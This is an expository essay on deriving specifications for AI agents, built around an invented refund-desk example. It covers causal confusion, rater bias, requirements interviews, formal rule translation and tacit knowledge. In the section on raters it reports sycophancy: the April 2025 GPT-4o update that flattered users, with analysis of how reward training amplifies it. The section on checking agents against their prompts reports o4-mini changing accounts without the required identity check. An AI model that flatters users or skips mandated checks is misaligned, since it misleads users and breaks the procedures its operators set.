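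They tested this on five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. One imitator saw only the normal state of the task, and the other also saw the expert's previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small symbol on the screen. The second imitator needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did, even though the extra information ought to have been harmless. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings better than the first imitator but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in a realistic video game. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

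This is bad news for the usual check, which is to set aside part of the data and see whether the learned rule fits it. If the refund company set aside 200 cases, every refund in them would also have gone out on a weekday. What the agent needs to know is

P(pay | do(Saturday))

where *do* means that someone makes it Saturday and leaves everything else alone, including whether a clerk is at the desk. The log can provide only P(pay | Saturday), which is zero because the office was closed.

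De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to find out which inputs the expert's actions depend on. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. The program can play using different subsets and compare the scores, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. On the two simplest tasks, a few dozen trial games closed most of the gap, and a few questions to the expert also helped. The questions didn't work on the video games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. At the refund desk, the question would be, "If you were at your desk on a Saturday, would you pay this?"

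Later work has found the same problem in many settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a widespread version in which the learner mostly repeats the previous action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons also had the problem, even when there were many comparisons.

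More data helps only if it separates the reason for a behaviour from the circumstances in which it was recorded. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own instruction and camera position. When they paired an instruction with the other set's camera position, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time, because it had learned to rely on the camera position. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success on the unfamiliar pairings to 75%. In a simulation, however, raising the number of camera positions from two to ten while giving each task its own position reduced success to zero.

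A public holiday could serve the same purpose in the refund log as the third object. If staff paid no refunds on a Monday when the office was closed, but paid a few on a Saturday when it opened for stocktaking, the day of the week would no longer explain the pattern. The invented log has no such days, so the company would have to create one or ask what explains the pattern.

### Testing a rule by breaking it

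With software, we can break a suspicious rule on purpose and see whether anything goes wrong. Gabel and Su (2012), in *Testing Mined Specifications*, automated this for rules about the order of calls in Java programs. Given the rule "call *a* before *b*", their tool runs the program's tests while delaying each call to *a* until *b* has finished. If the tests fail, the rule is probably real; otherwise, the order was a coincidence. The tool keeps delays as short as possible so that a failure is more likely to come from the broken rule than from some other disturbance.

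They ran it on 7,848 mined rules from ten programs:

| What happened | Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool broke the rule and the tests still passed | 4,303 | Probably false |
| The program crashed before the tool had broken the rule | 1,845 | Probably false, on weak evidence |
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | Unimportant |
| The tool broke the rule and the program crashed or failed its tests | 737 | Probably true |

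Of the rules, 55% had a working counterexample and only 9% looked real. The researchers read the code for 25 of the rejected rules and agreed with the tool on all of them. For 476 of the 737 probable rules, the program kept running after the violation and failed its tests only later. A programmer could easily miss rules of this kind.

The method handles the weekday rule much better than counting does. The company could let a few trusted staff pay refunds on a Saturday and see whether anyone is worse off. But the result depends on what the tests check. Suppose the company tests only whether the right amount reaches the customer. Skipping the supervisor's approval passes this test almost every time, so the method would discard the approval rule along with the weekday rule. Gabel and Su acknowledge that a perfect test of correctness would require the complete specification that the miner is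 supposed to find. Their built-in substitute for hand-written tests records what the original program does with random inputs and treats that as correct, so it doesn't help if the original program is wrong.

Some rules are also too dangerous to break. Nobody should find out what the phone calls are for by leaving them out.

### Rare cases are missing

A log can be accurate and unbiased and still be too short. If an event occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, independently of one another, the probability that *n* cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the log can't rule out with 95% confidence:

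*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the refund log, *n* is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%, or about one case in 330. An event that happens once in 500 cases is below this limit and has about a 14% chance of never appearing in a log of 1,000 cases. An agent that handles 50,000 cases a year would meet such an event about 100 times.

The relevant *n* is often much smaller than the number of cases in the log. Only 40 refunds went to a different card. Even if none of the 40 phone calls exposed a fraudster, fraudsters could be behind up to 7% of such requests. The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but people who profit from refunds will probably behave differently once they realise that an agent is handling the requests.

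A longer log doesn't help a miner with a minimum support of 0.05 find a rule about a one-in-500 event, because the rule's support stays near 0.002.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) measured both this problem and causal confusion on a robot arm that picks up objects. In successful demonstrations, the gripper closes and then the arm lifts. A robot trained on 500 such demonstrations also lifted its arm in 82% of trials in which the gripper had closed on nothing. In another test, an irrelevant object near the robot's wrist camera drew the arm away from its target in 68% of trials.

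| Training data | Lifts after an empty grasp | Reaches for the irrelevant object |
|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 82% | 68% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 80% | 66% |
| 500, plus recordings of random movements and failed attempts | 44% | 64% |
| 500, with irrelevant objects edited into the camera images | 80% | 36% |
| 500, with both changes and more detailed instructions | 24% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern is clear. Doubling the demonstrations had almost no effect. The extra recordings and the edited images each nearly halved the failure they targeted, and the full combination cut both failures by about 70%.

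Better labels can't replace missing cases, because evidence can't provide more information about a decision than the decision's *entropy*, a measure of how much it varies in the data. If the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, the entropy is zero, and a learner has no other action to connect to the sight of an empty gripper. As Liu and colleagues point out, relabelling old recordings can't create a correction that nobody recorded.

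The best remedy is therefore to collect the missing cases. The company could search older logs for fraud, or send its clerks twenty staged requests from "customers" with stolen accounts and record how the clerks respond. Staged cases can only cover dangers that someone has thought of, and the company should keep them separate when it estimates how common each kind of case is.

### Raters reward the wrong thing

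Ratings may reflect something other than quality, even though they seem safer than logs because they contain a person's judgement. For example, a customer who gets a refund will probably give a thumbs-up whether or not the company owed it.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive agreement and flattery). In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,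 OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before launch failed in a similar way. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. If ratings have distorted the training, collecting more ratings from the same kind of people is a poor way to detect the distortion.

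OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how much of the damage the thumbs-up data caused. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has since measured more directly whether people prefer sycophantic answers, using three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

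| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and part of it is for agreeing with people who are right. But voters on Chatbot Arena, who are ordinary users comparing two anonymous models, strongly favoured answers that agreed even when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and those people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. So the specification a company infers from ratings can depend on whom it asks and how.

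Even a small preference can matter a great deal after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this in two stages: the reward function absorbs a bias in people's choices, and training then pushes the model towards high-reward answers. A simplified calculation shows how strong the second stage can be. Suppose people choose a sycophantic answer over an honest one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1, turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Developers usually train the model to maximise reward minus a penalty, λ, for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the sycophantic answer by

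exp(0.2/λ)

With λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4. A model that gave the sycophantic answer 20% of the time would then give it 65% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the example shows how a weak bias in the data can become a strong bias in the agent.

There is also evidence that ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objected appeared later, in the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people also rated a deliberately more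 sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one.

Features other than flattery also influence ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from a chatbot with how they rated its answers. The features that most influenced their ratings, above all answer length, were not in the survey of priorities.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't mostly reward agreement in cases that call for correction. This seems right to me, though incomplete.

 

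It does require someone to decide which claims are valid, and at the refund desk that means deciding which unhappy customers were owed a refund.

### Copied discrimination

Staff accepted late returns from 40 of 50 customers who wrote in the main language and from 25 of 50 who wrote in another. If staff had treated both groups alike, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 600 logs. An agent that imitates the staff will reproduce the gap and may widen it. For example, if the agent accepts a return when staff would have accepted at least 60% of similar ones and rejects it otherwise, it will accept every late return from the first group and none from the second.

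Deleting the language column doesn't solve this, because other columns contain some of the same information. Suppose 90% of the customers who write in another language have a foreign address, compared with 10% of the others. A model given only addresses learns to accept 77% of late returns from domestic addresses and 53% from foreign ones. The gap between the two language groups shrinks from 30 points to about 19 and becomes harder to find.

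In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London developed a program to do the first screening of applicants, based on a careful analysis of how its staff chose them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with those of the selection panel. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality later found that the school had discriminated against women and ethnic minorities. As many as 60 of the 2,500 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The school measured the program by its agreement with the panel, so copying the panel's prejudice improved its score.

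The company could make the two acceptance rates equal, but it would have to choose the rate. Accepting 80% from everyone assumes that staff were too strict with one group, and accepting 50% assumes that they were too generous to the other. Equal rates might also be wrong if one group's returns were on average much later. A better remedy is to hide the language and address, give the 100 cases to reviewers with a written policy on late returns, and train the agent on the new decisions. This takes more work, mostly to agree on the policy.

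### What the log cannot settle

Suppose two companies have identical refund logs. Both pay refunds only on weekdays, one because its office closes at weekends and the other because its bank checks for fraud only on weekdays. Only the second wants to keep the rule. Cleaning the log, weighting its cases and labelling them automatically all use the same data, so they produce the same specification for both companies, which is wrong for one of them. The same problem arises with late returns if one company meant to accept 80% of them and the other 50%.

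The successful methods also used information from outside the behavioural data. Le Goues and Weimer had rules that people had already judged, Gabel and Su had tests, and de Haan and colleagues had the game's score or an expert to question. Outcome labels help for the same reason, as they did in Kang and colleagues' bank and helpdesk tasks, where someone had already defined the correct final records. An LLM's general knowledge also comes from outside the log, but it can't distinguish the two companies unless one of them mentions its bank.

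Sometimes very little outside judgement is enough. A manager can settle the weekday rule in one sentence, and the pattern in the log is a good reason to ask. It is much harder to know what to ask about the one-in-500 case that the log doesn't contain.

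## Eliciting requirements from stakeholders

Someone still has to ask the manager to settle the weekday question. *Requirements elicitation* is the structured process of finding out from stakeholders what a system should do. Software engineers have done it for decades, mostly through interviews, and nearly all of their methods apply to agents. They can now also use a language model to ask the questions.

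### Whom to ask, and how

Eliciting requirements starts with listing the stakeholders. At the refund desk, clerks know how cases are handled, supervisors decide the large ones, the finance team is accountable for losses, and customers wait for their money. The list can easily omit people, such as customers who write in another language. They do worst under the current practice and may have nobody in the office to represent them.

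*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes the usual interview process. The analyst prepares questions, holds the interviews, documents the answers, and reconciles them into a single set of requirements. A fixed list of questions makes the answers easy to compare but doesn't let the analyst follow up on unexpected ones. An open conversation does, but its answers are harder to compare, so many analysts prepare some questions and improvise the rest.

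Improvising well is difficult. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, compiled 28 common interviewer mistakes from 14 papers. The mistakes include accepting unclear answers, leaving assumptions unexamined, asking about several requirements at once, and asking the interviewee to design the solution. Suppose the refund manager says that large refunds need sign-off. An interviewer who just writes this down won't learn what counts as large, whether two refunds of $150 to the same customer count as one, or what should happen when the supervisor is out.

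Analysts also watch people work. An hour beside a clerk would reveal the phone calls, which the manager might not think to mention.

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006), Davis, Dieste and colleagues reviewed experiments on these techniques and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Surprisingly, the analyst's experience made no clear difference.

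### From a goal to testable rules

Interviews produce a mixture of wishes, habits and solutions. To sort them, analysts ask "why?" about each statement to find the goal behind it, and "how?" about each goal to find out what would achieve it. The answers form a goal tree. Here is one for the refund agent:

- **Customers get the money the company owes them, and nobody else gets any.** This needs all of the following:
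  - **Refunds arrive quickly.**
    - The agent pays within an hour of the decision, on any day of the week.
    - If no supervisor answers within four hours, the agent tells the customer when to expect a decision.
  - **Wrong payments are rare.**
    - A supervisor approves the particular refund before the agent pays more than $200.
    - Supervisors read a case before they approve it.
    - Before a refund goes to a different card, the customer confirms the request, *either* in a call to the number on file *or* by logging in and entering the card in a secure form.
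  - **Customers with the same case get the same decision.**
    - The decision on a late return doesn't change when a tester translates the customer's message into another language.

Nobody can test "quickly" or "rare", so the analyst keeps asking "how?" until every branch ends in something one party can do and a tester can check. The log records how long customers waited but not how long was too long, so a person has to set the four-hour limit.

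The weekday rule isn't in the tree because no goal lies behind it. When asked why staff pay only on weekdays, the manager answers that the office closes at weekends. At the company whose bank checks for fraud only on weekdays, the same question leads to the goal "wrong payments are rare", so the rule stays. Asking the reason for the phone calls reveals a purpose that a secure form could serve as well, so the call becomes one of two options.

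One of the rules is a duty for supervisors, not the agent, so in Jackson's scheme it belongs to the environment. For supervisors to be able to fulfil it, the company might have to limit how many requests the agent can send a supervisor in a day.

### Scenarios, prototypes and conflicts

People often agree to a rule in the abstract but object when they see what it does, so analysts walk them through scenarios. For example, an analyst might ask a manager what the agent should do first if a customer writes at six o'clock on a Friday, after the supervisor has gone home, to say that her card was stolen and she wants her $350 refund on a new one. This case involves the approval rule, the different-card rule and the four-hour limit, and the manager may notice that nobody has decided who approves refunds at weekends.

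A prototype serves the same purpose but requires less imagination. The company could have the agent draft decisions on 50 old cases, without issuing any payments, and have clerks mark the decisions they disagree with.

Stakeholders sometimes disagree with each other. Suppose finance wants approval for every refund above $100, while customer service wants same-day payment. Going back up the tree helps, because finance wants approvals only to limit losses. Both departments might accept the $200 limit plus a random check of smaller refunds. If no option satisfies both, someone with authority has to choose. The analyst should record who chose and why, so that a later team can reopen the question when circumstances change.

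Finally, the stakeholders confirm the result. It works better to show each person a few cases where the rules lead to a decision they might not expect than to read them a list of the rules. Reading out the list is a weak check because people tend to agree to it without thinking it through.

### Language models as interviewers

Eliciting requirements takes skilled people a lot of time. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that a language model should ask the questions. They call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. Much of the later work follows the same pattern. The model is given a short description of the subject and the conversation so far, and writes the next question. Afterwards, a model reads the whole conversation and predicts what the user would decide in new cases.

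GPT-4 questioned users in one of three ways: it invented an example for them to judge, asked a yes-or-no question, or asked an open-ended one. It also made the predictions. The 388 participants each specified which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes. For comparison, the rest wrote a paragraph of instructions or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

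Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability the model gave to the user's actual answers and how quickly it rose during the conversation. On this combined score, the questioning methods beat user-written instructions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the instructions in every subject, though their advantage on the bread question wasn't statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

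For email addresses, the written instructions made predictions slightly worse than no instructions. This may be noise, but some participants didn't follow the rules they had written. One wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about an invented example would have revealed this inconsistency immediately.

Korn and colleagues tested something closer to a real requirements interview than these five-minute conversations about one person's tastes. Their chatbot, LLMREI, ran on GPT-4o and held 33 interviews. The participants, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or ski resort who needed new software. One version of the chatbot had a three-sentence prompt, and the other had a long prompt with interview guidelines and advice on avoiding mistakes.

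The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski resort. The model did better with the short prompt than with the long one, recovering 60.94% of the requirements fully and another 12.76% partly. With the short prompt, it found every requirement at least once, while with the long prompt it never found two of the salon's. This is probably because the short prompt left the model freer to follow the conversation. About 60% of its questions with the short prompt built on what the interviewee had said or added a new idea, compared with 43% with the long prompt.

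This freedom has drawbacks. LLMREI sometimes steered the conversation with its own suggestions, such as loyalty programmes and appointment reminders. In one interview, the bot asked the salon owner to describe how a booking should work. She said she wasn't sure and asked for help, so the bot wrote the scenario itself. A requirement obtained this way may be the model's idea, recorded as the stakeholder's. The bot also ended interviews early when people seemed short of time, skipping the summary and the question about whom else to ask.

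The researchers compared LLMREI's mistakes with those in 18 interviews by trained students from an earlier study, using the same questionnaire, and found that LLMREI made about as many. They didn't measure what share of the requirements a human interviewer would have recovered, so there is no human figure to compare with LLMREI's 61%. The role-players had also just read a description containing the requirements, whereas real salon owners have no such description and some of their needs are tacit.

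Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o write the next question at each of 20 points in real interviews about how people find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. One group of 64 people rated these questions, and another rated the questions the human interviewers had asked. GPT-4o's questions scored about 0.2 points higher on a six-point scale for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

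In a second experiment, GPT-4o and an analyst with three years of industry experience each rewrote questions to avoid a specified mistake. Raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). The paper converts this into a 93.5% chance that GPT-4o writes the better question, but its printed formula gives 73%, which is much closer to the observed share. Only one analyst wrote the human versions, and no interviewee answered any of the new questions, so the raters judged only whether a question looked informative.

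*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) sets a task that closely resembles the refund company's. The system under test plays a consultant who must write the policy for a shop's support agent. A simulated client provides approved case transcripts, old emails, web pages and slides. These records contain most of the rules, but only the client knows the rest. The records also contradict each other on some points, and only the client knows which version is current. The client expects the consultant to work through the records rather than ask about everything, so the consultant has to identify what the records can't settle and ask about that.

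### Agents that ask before they start

Most people give an agent a task by typing a sentence or two, without being interviewed about what they want. The agent must then decide whether that is enough to begin. Researchers have studied this decision mainly in coding agents, because tests can show whether the finished program does what the user wanted.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The models had trouble telling the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. But when they did ask about an incomplete task, they got useful answers, and performance rose by up to 74% over working without asking. Deciding when to ask was therefore a large part of the problem, because an agent has to guess if it never asks but will annoy its users if it always does. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to reduce that burden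 on users by training models to ask better questions.

*ClarEval* (2026) distinguishes three ways a request can be incomplete. A language model rewrites clear coding problems by removing the goal, leaving out constraints, or replacing precise terms with vague ones. It then lists what an agent would have to ask to recover the original. The same distinctions apply to an agent that handles refunds. "Handle this refund request" lacks a goal if the company hasn't said whether the agent should pay or only recommend. "Refund late returns" lacks a constraint, and "refund reasonable requests" contains a vague term.

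In these benchmarks, someone wrote a complete description first, so a complete answer always exists, whereas a real user may not have decided yet. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives the agent more realistic starting material. The agent plays a freelancer who reads the job description, code and attachments, then questions a simulated client before building anything. Its instructions discourage generic questionnaires and include a warning that also applies to specification mining: "Existing source behavior is evidence, not proof of the Client's intended new behavior."

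### Asking the public

A general-purpose chatbot has far too many stakeholders to interview. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. In this experiment, called *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants voted on short statements on a website and could add their own. The organisers kept statements with support from groups that otherwise voted differently, removed duplicates, and reworded those that remained as principles for constitutional AI.

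About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias.

In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some of them and set others aside.

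This second method is partly inference, because someone has to work out a rule from the rankings. In both projects, participants supplied the opinions, but company staff decided how to turn them into rules and which rules to use.

### From words to checkable rules

Even after stakeholders confirm a requirement, someone has to translate it from natural language into a formal language before it can be checked automatically. The translation can be syntactically valid and still mean something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for verifying agents. Its main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations preserved the original meaning.

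These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower one is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model, after training on the task. Both models had to translate descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem has a domain file, which defines the possible actions and their effects, and a problem file, which gives the starting situation and the goal. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

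Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% had a solution, so checking whether a planner can solve the problem catches hardly any of the errors. Zuo and colleagues instead turned each translation and the correct version into graphs of objects and facts, added whatever the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched.

The benchmark is less relevant to safety rules than its use in the review suggests. The models received the domain file, which defines all the actions and their effects, and wrote only the starting situation and the goal. No translation involved a rule like "get approval before paying". A significant share of the errors also came from models adding object types that the domain file doesn't use, probably because they had seen other versions of the same puzzles in training. These files are wrong, but the models may well have understood the descriptions.

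The figures are also old. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 60 of these problems, with up to two rounds of repair. The model got 26.7% right, and 41.7% when the prompt included one worked example. It got 84.2% right without an example on similar puzzles from another collection, so the result depends heavily on how the descriptions are written. The results change more with a stronger model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system in which GPT-5.4 writes PDDL for a planner solved every problem in three of four sets of planning tasks, and more than 90% in the fourth.

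A second model is not yet a reliable check on the first. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether translations were faithful and compared 24 of its verdicts with their own. Thirteen matched, about as many as would be expected by chance.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) provides more relevant evidence for temporal rules like the refund desk's. Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81%, and Claude Opus 4.5 75%.

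Long requirements weren't necessarily the hard ones. The models did worst on a permission with exceptions, where only 17% of the formulas were correct. At the refund desk, such a rule might be "the agent may refund to a different card unless the account has a fraud alert". The typical mistake would look like this:

□ ((different_card ∧ ¬fraud_alert) → refund_allowed)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula looks right, but if the account does have a fraud alert, the part before the arrow is false, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. A monitor using this formula would never object to a refund on a flagged account. The company needs

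□ (refund_to_different_card → ¬fraud_alert)

The models also tended to leave out half of a two-sided rule. One requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tries to prevent such omissions by having the model break a requirement into its parts before a formula is built from them.

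Even a correct formula needs someone to define its terms. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) turned the written policies of τ-bench into automatic checks. One check tested whether the customer had identified the booking. The program looked for the six-character reservation code, though customers usually describe the trip, and a customer who said "New York" failed the check because the booking listed "JFK". The researchers had to correct the labels before using them.

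For now, the careful approach is to have a model draft the rules and a person correct them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) did this for the shop, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench and produced 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a program can enforce when the agent calls a tool, and two are stricter than the policy they came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies for the same benchmark into Datalog, a simpler rule language.

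### Checking agents against their own prompts

Many companies have already written down what they want from an agent in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it talks to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from this prompt and from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The model may extract only rules that the text states explicitly. It sorts them by whether they concern what the agent says, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, or the values it passes to a tool. For τ²-bench's airline agent, it found 68 rules about what the agent says and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex then makes further calls to the model to compare a trace with the rules and score the trace.

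Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of Claude's 58 traces with a perfect score on the benchmark, which checks only the result, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude did 449 times and which rarely matters to a customer. A rarer violation matters much more: in seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without the required check of the customer's identity. The prompt states both rules as plain instructions, so counting violations doesn't show which ones are serious, and a stakeholder would have to say.

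The extraction seems fairly accurate, though the checks were small. In the telecom traces, people examined 13 reported violations and found no false alarms. Of ten extracted rules, nine matched the prompt and one omitted the condition under which it applied. Such omissions are dangerous because a rule to "refund late returns" could cost much more than one to "refund late returns if the item was faulty".

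AgentPex also has the model predict, from the customer's request, which steps the agent should take. In one airline trace, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex lowered its score for not looking them up again afterwards. That extra check may be good practice, but it came from the model's predicted plan, so the airline would have to ask whether anyone wants it before treating it as a requirement.

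## What stakeholders leave out or cannot say

Asking the airline helps only if somebody there knows the answer and gives it. The supervisor at the refund desk knows that clerks phone a customer before they send money to a different card, and she made those calls herself for years. But she never mentions them in an hour-long interview about refunds, and the analyst, who has never worked at a refund desk, has no reason to ask.

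### Steps too familiar to mention

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". He meant skills like recognising a face, which nearly everyone can do but nobody can explain. The supervisor, by contrast, could describe the phone call in one sentence. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, count both as tacit knowledge, because they use the term for anything a customer knows but doesn't pass on to the analyst.

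They build on a framework that Gervasi and colleagues published in 2013, which sorts relevant knowledge by whether the person can bring it to mind (*accessible*), can put it into words (*expressible*) and has actually said it (*articulated*). At the refund desk, that might look like this:

| What staff know | Accessible | Expressible | Articulated | What could bring it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
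| Refunds above $200 need approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already known |
| Clerks phone before using a different card | Yes | Yes | No | A question about that step |
| Some customers' emails "feel wrong" | Yes | Partly | Vaguely | Going through real emails together |
| Clerks read more slowly when an order looks unusual | No | No | No | Watching them work |

An *unknown known* is something the customer knows but the analyst doesn't suspect. Once the analyst suspects it, it becomes a *known unknown*, which the analyst can often resolve by asking. In one of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. When the analyst asked whether the photo libraries stored their pictures as .jpg or .tiff files, the historian replied that there was no digital archive, which he had known all along but hadn't thought important.

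A wrong assumption revealed the missing fact there, and Ferrari and colleagues think analysts should use such misunderstandings deliberately. In 34 simulated interviews, they collected 232 remarks the analyst had found ambiguous. They judged that more than 90% of these had led to something the customer had not said or neither side had thought of. The researchers did the interviewing, selecting and judging themselves, and they warn readers not to generalise from the numbers. The approach also works only when the customer says something that puzzles the analyst, but the supervisor never mentions the phone calls.

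Zappavigna (2007) disagrees with Polanyi more directly. She argues that people do express what they know, through grammatical patterns they aren't aware of using, and that an interviewer can learn to unpack these patterns. For example, when a clerk says "then you make sure it's them", "make sure" may cover a phone call, the number on file and two security questions.

### How much experts omit

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured such omissions by recording three expert surgeons as they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the recordings with a list of steps they had compiled with the help of three other surgeons.

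| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The usual explanation for what stakeholders leave out is practice. According to Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, years of repetition make knowledge automatic, and people can no longer inspect it consciously. Leaving decisions out of an agent's instructions is particularly harmful, because an agent that is told which actions to take but not when to take them will do the same thing every time.

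The standard remedy is *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for drawing out what experts know, often through structured interviews. Campbell and colleagues' interviewers asked surgeons about the goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, each action and decision, the conditions for each alternative, and the standard for a good result. They wrote up each interview, had the surgeon correct the write-up, and merged six surgeons' accounts into one.

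In the 2014 study, the three experts described 20 of 46 steps unprompted and 31 after questioning, so a third of the procedure was still missing. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger benefit for a different operation. Surgeons who described it unaided omitted nearly 70% of the decision steps, and cognitive task analysis gave an account that was about 70% more complete and accurate. But the researchers interviewed only one surgeon that way, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the method or the surgeon.

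The recovered steps seem to matter. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 trainees to a course built on the merged account or the usual course. The first group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, and the second scored 15.14. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the first group, which may account for part of the difference.

Interviewing several experts helps less than one might hope, because they tend to leave out the same steps. Everyone at the refund desk, for example, leaves out the phone call for the same reason. If each expert instead left out a random third of the steps, three experts would all omit any given step only about 4% of the time.

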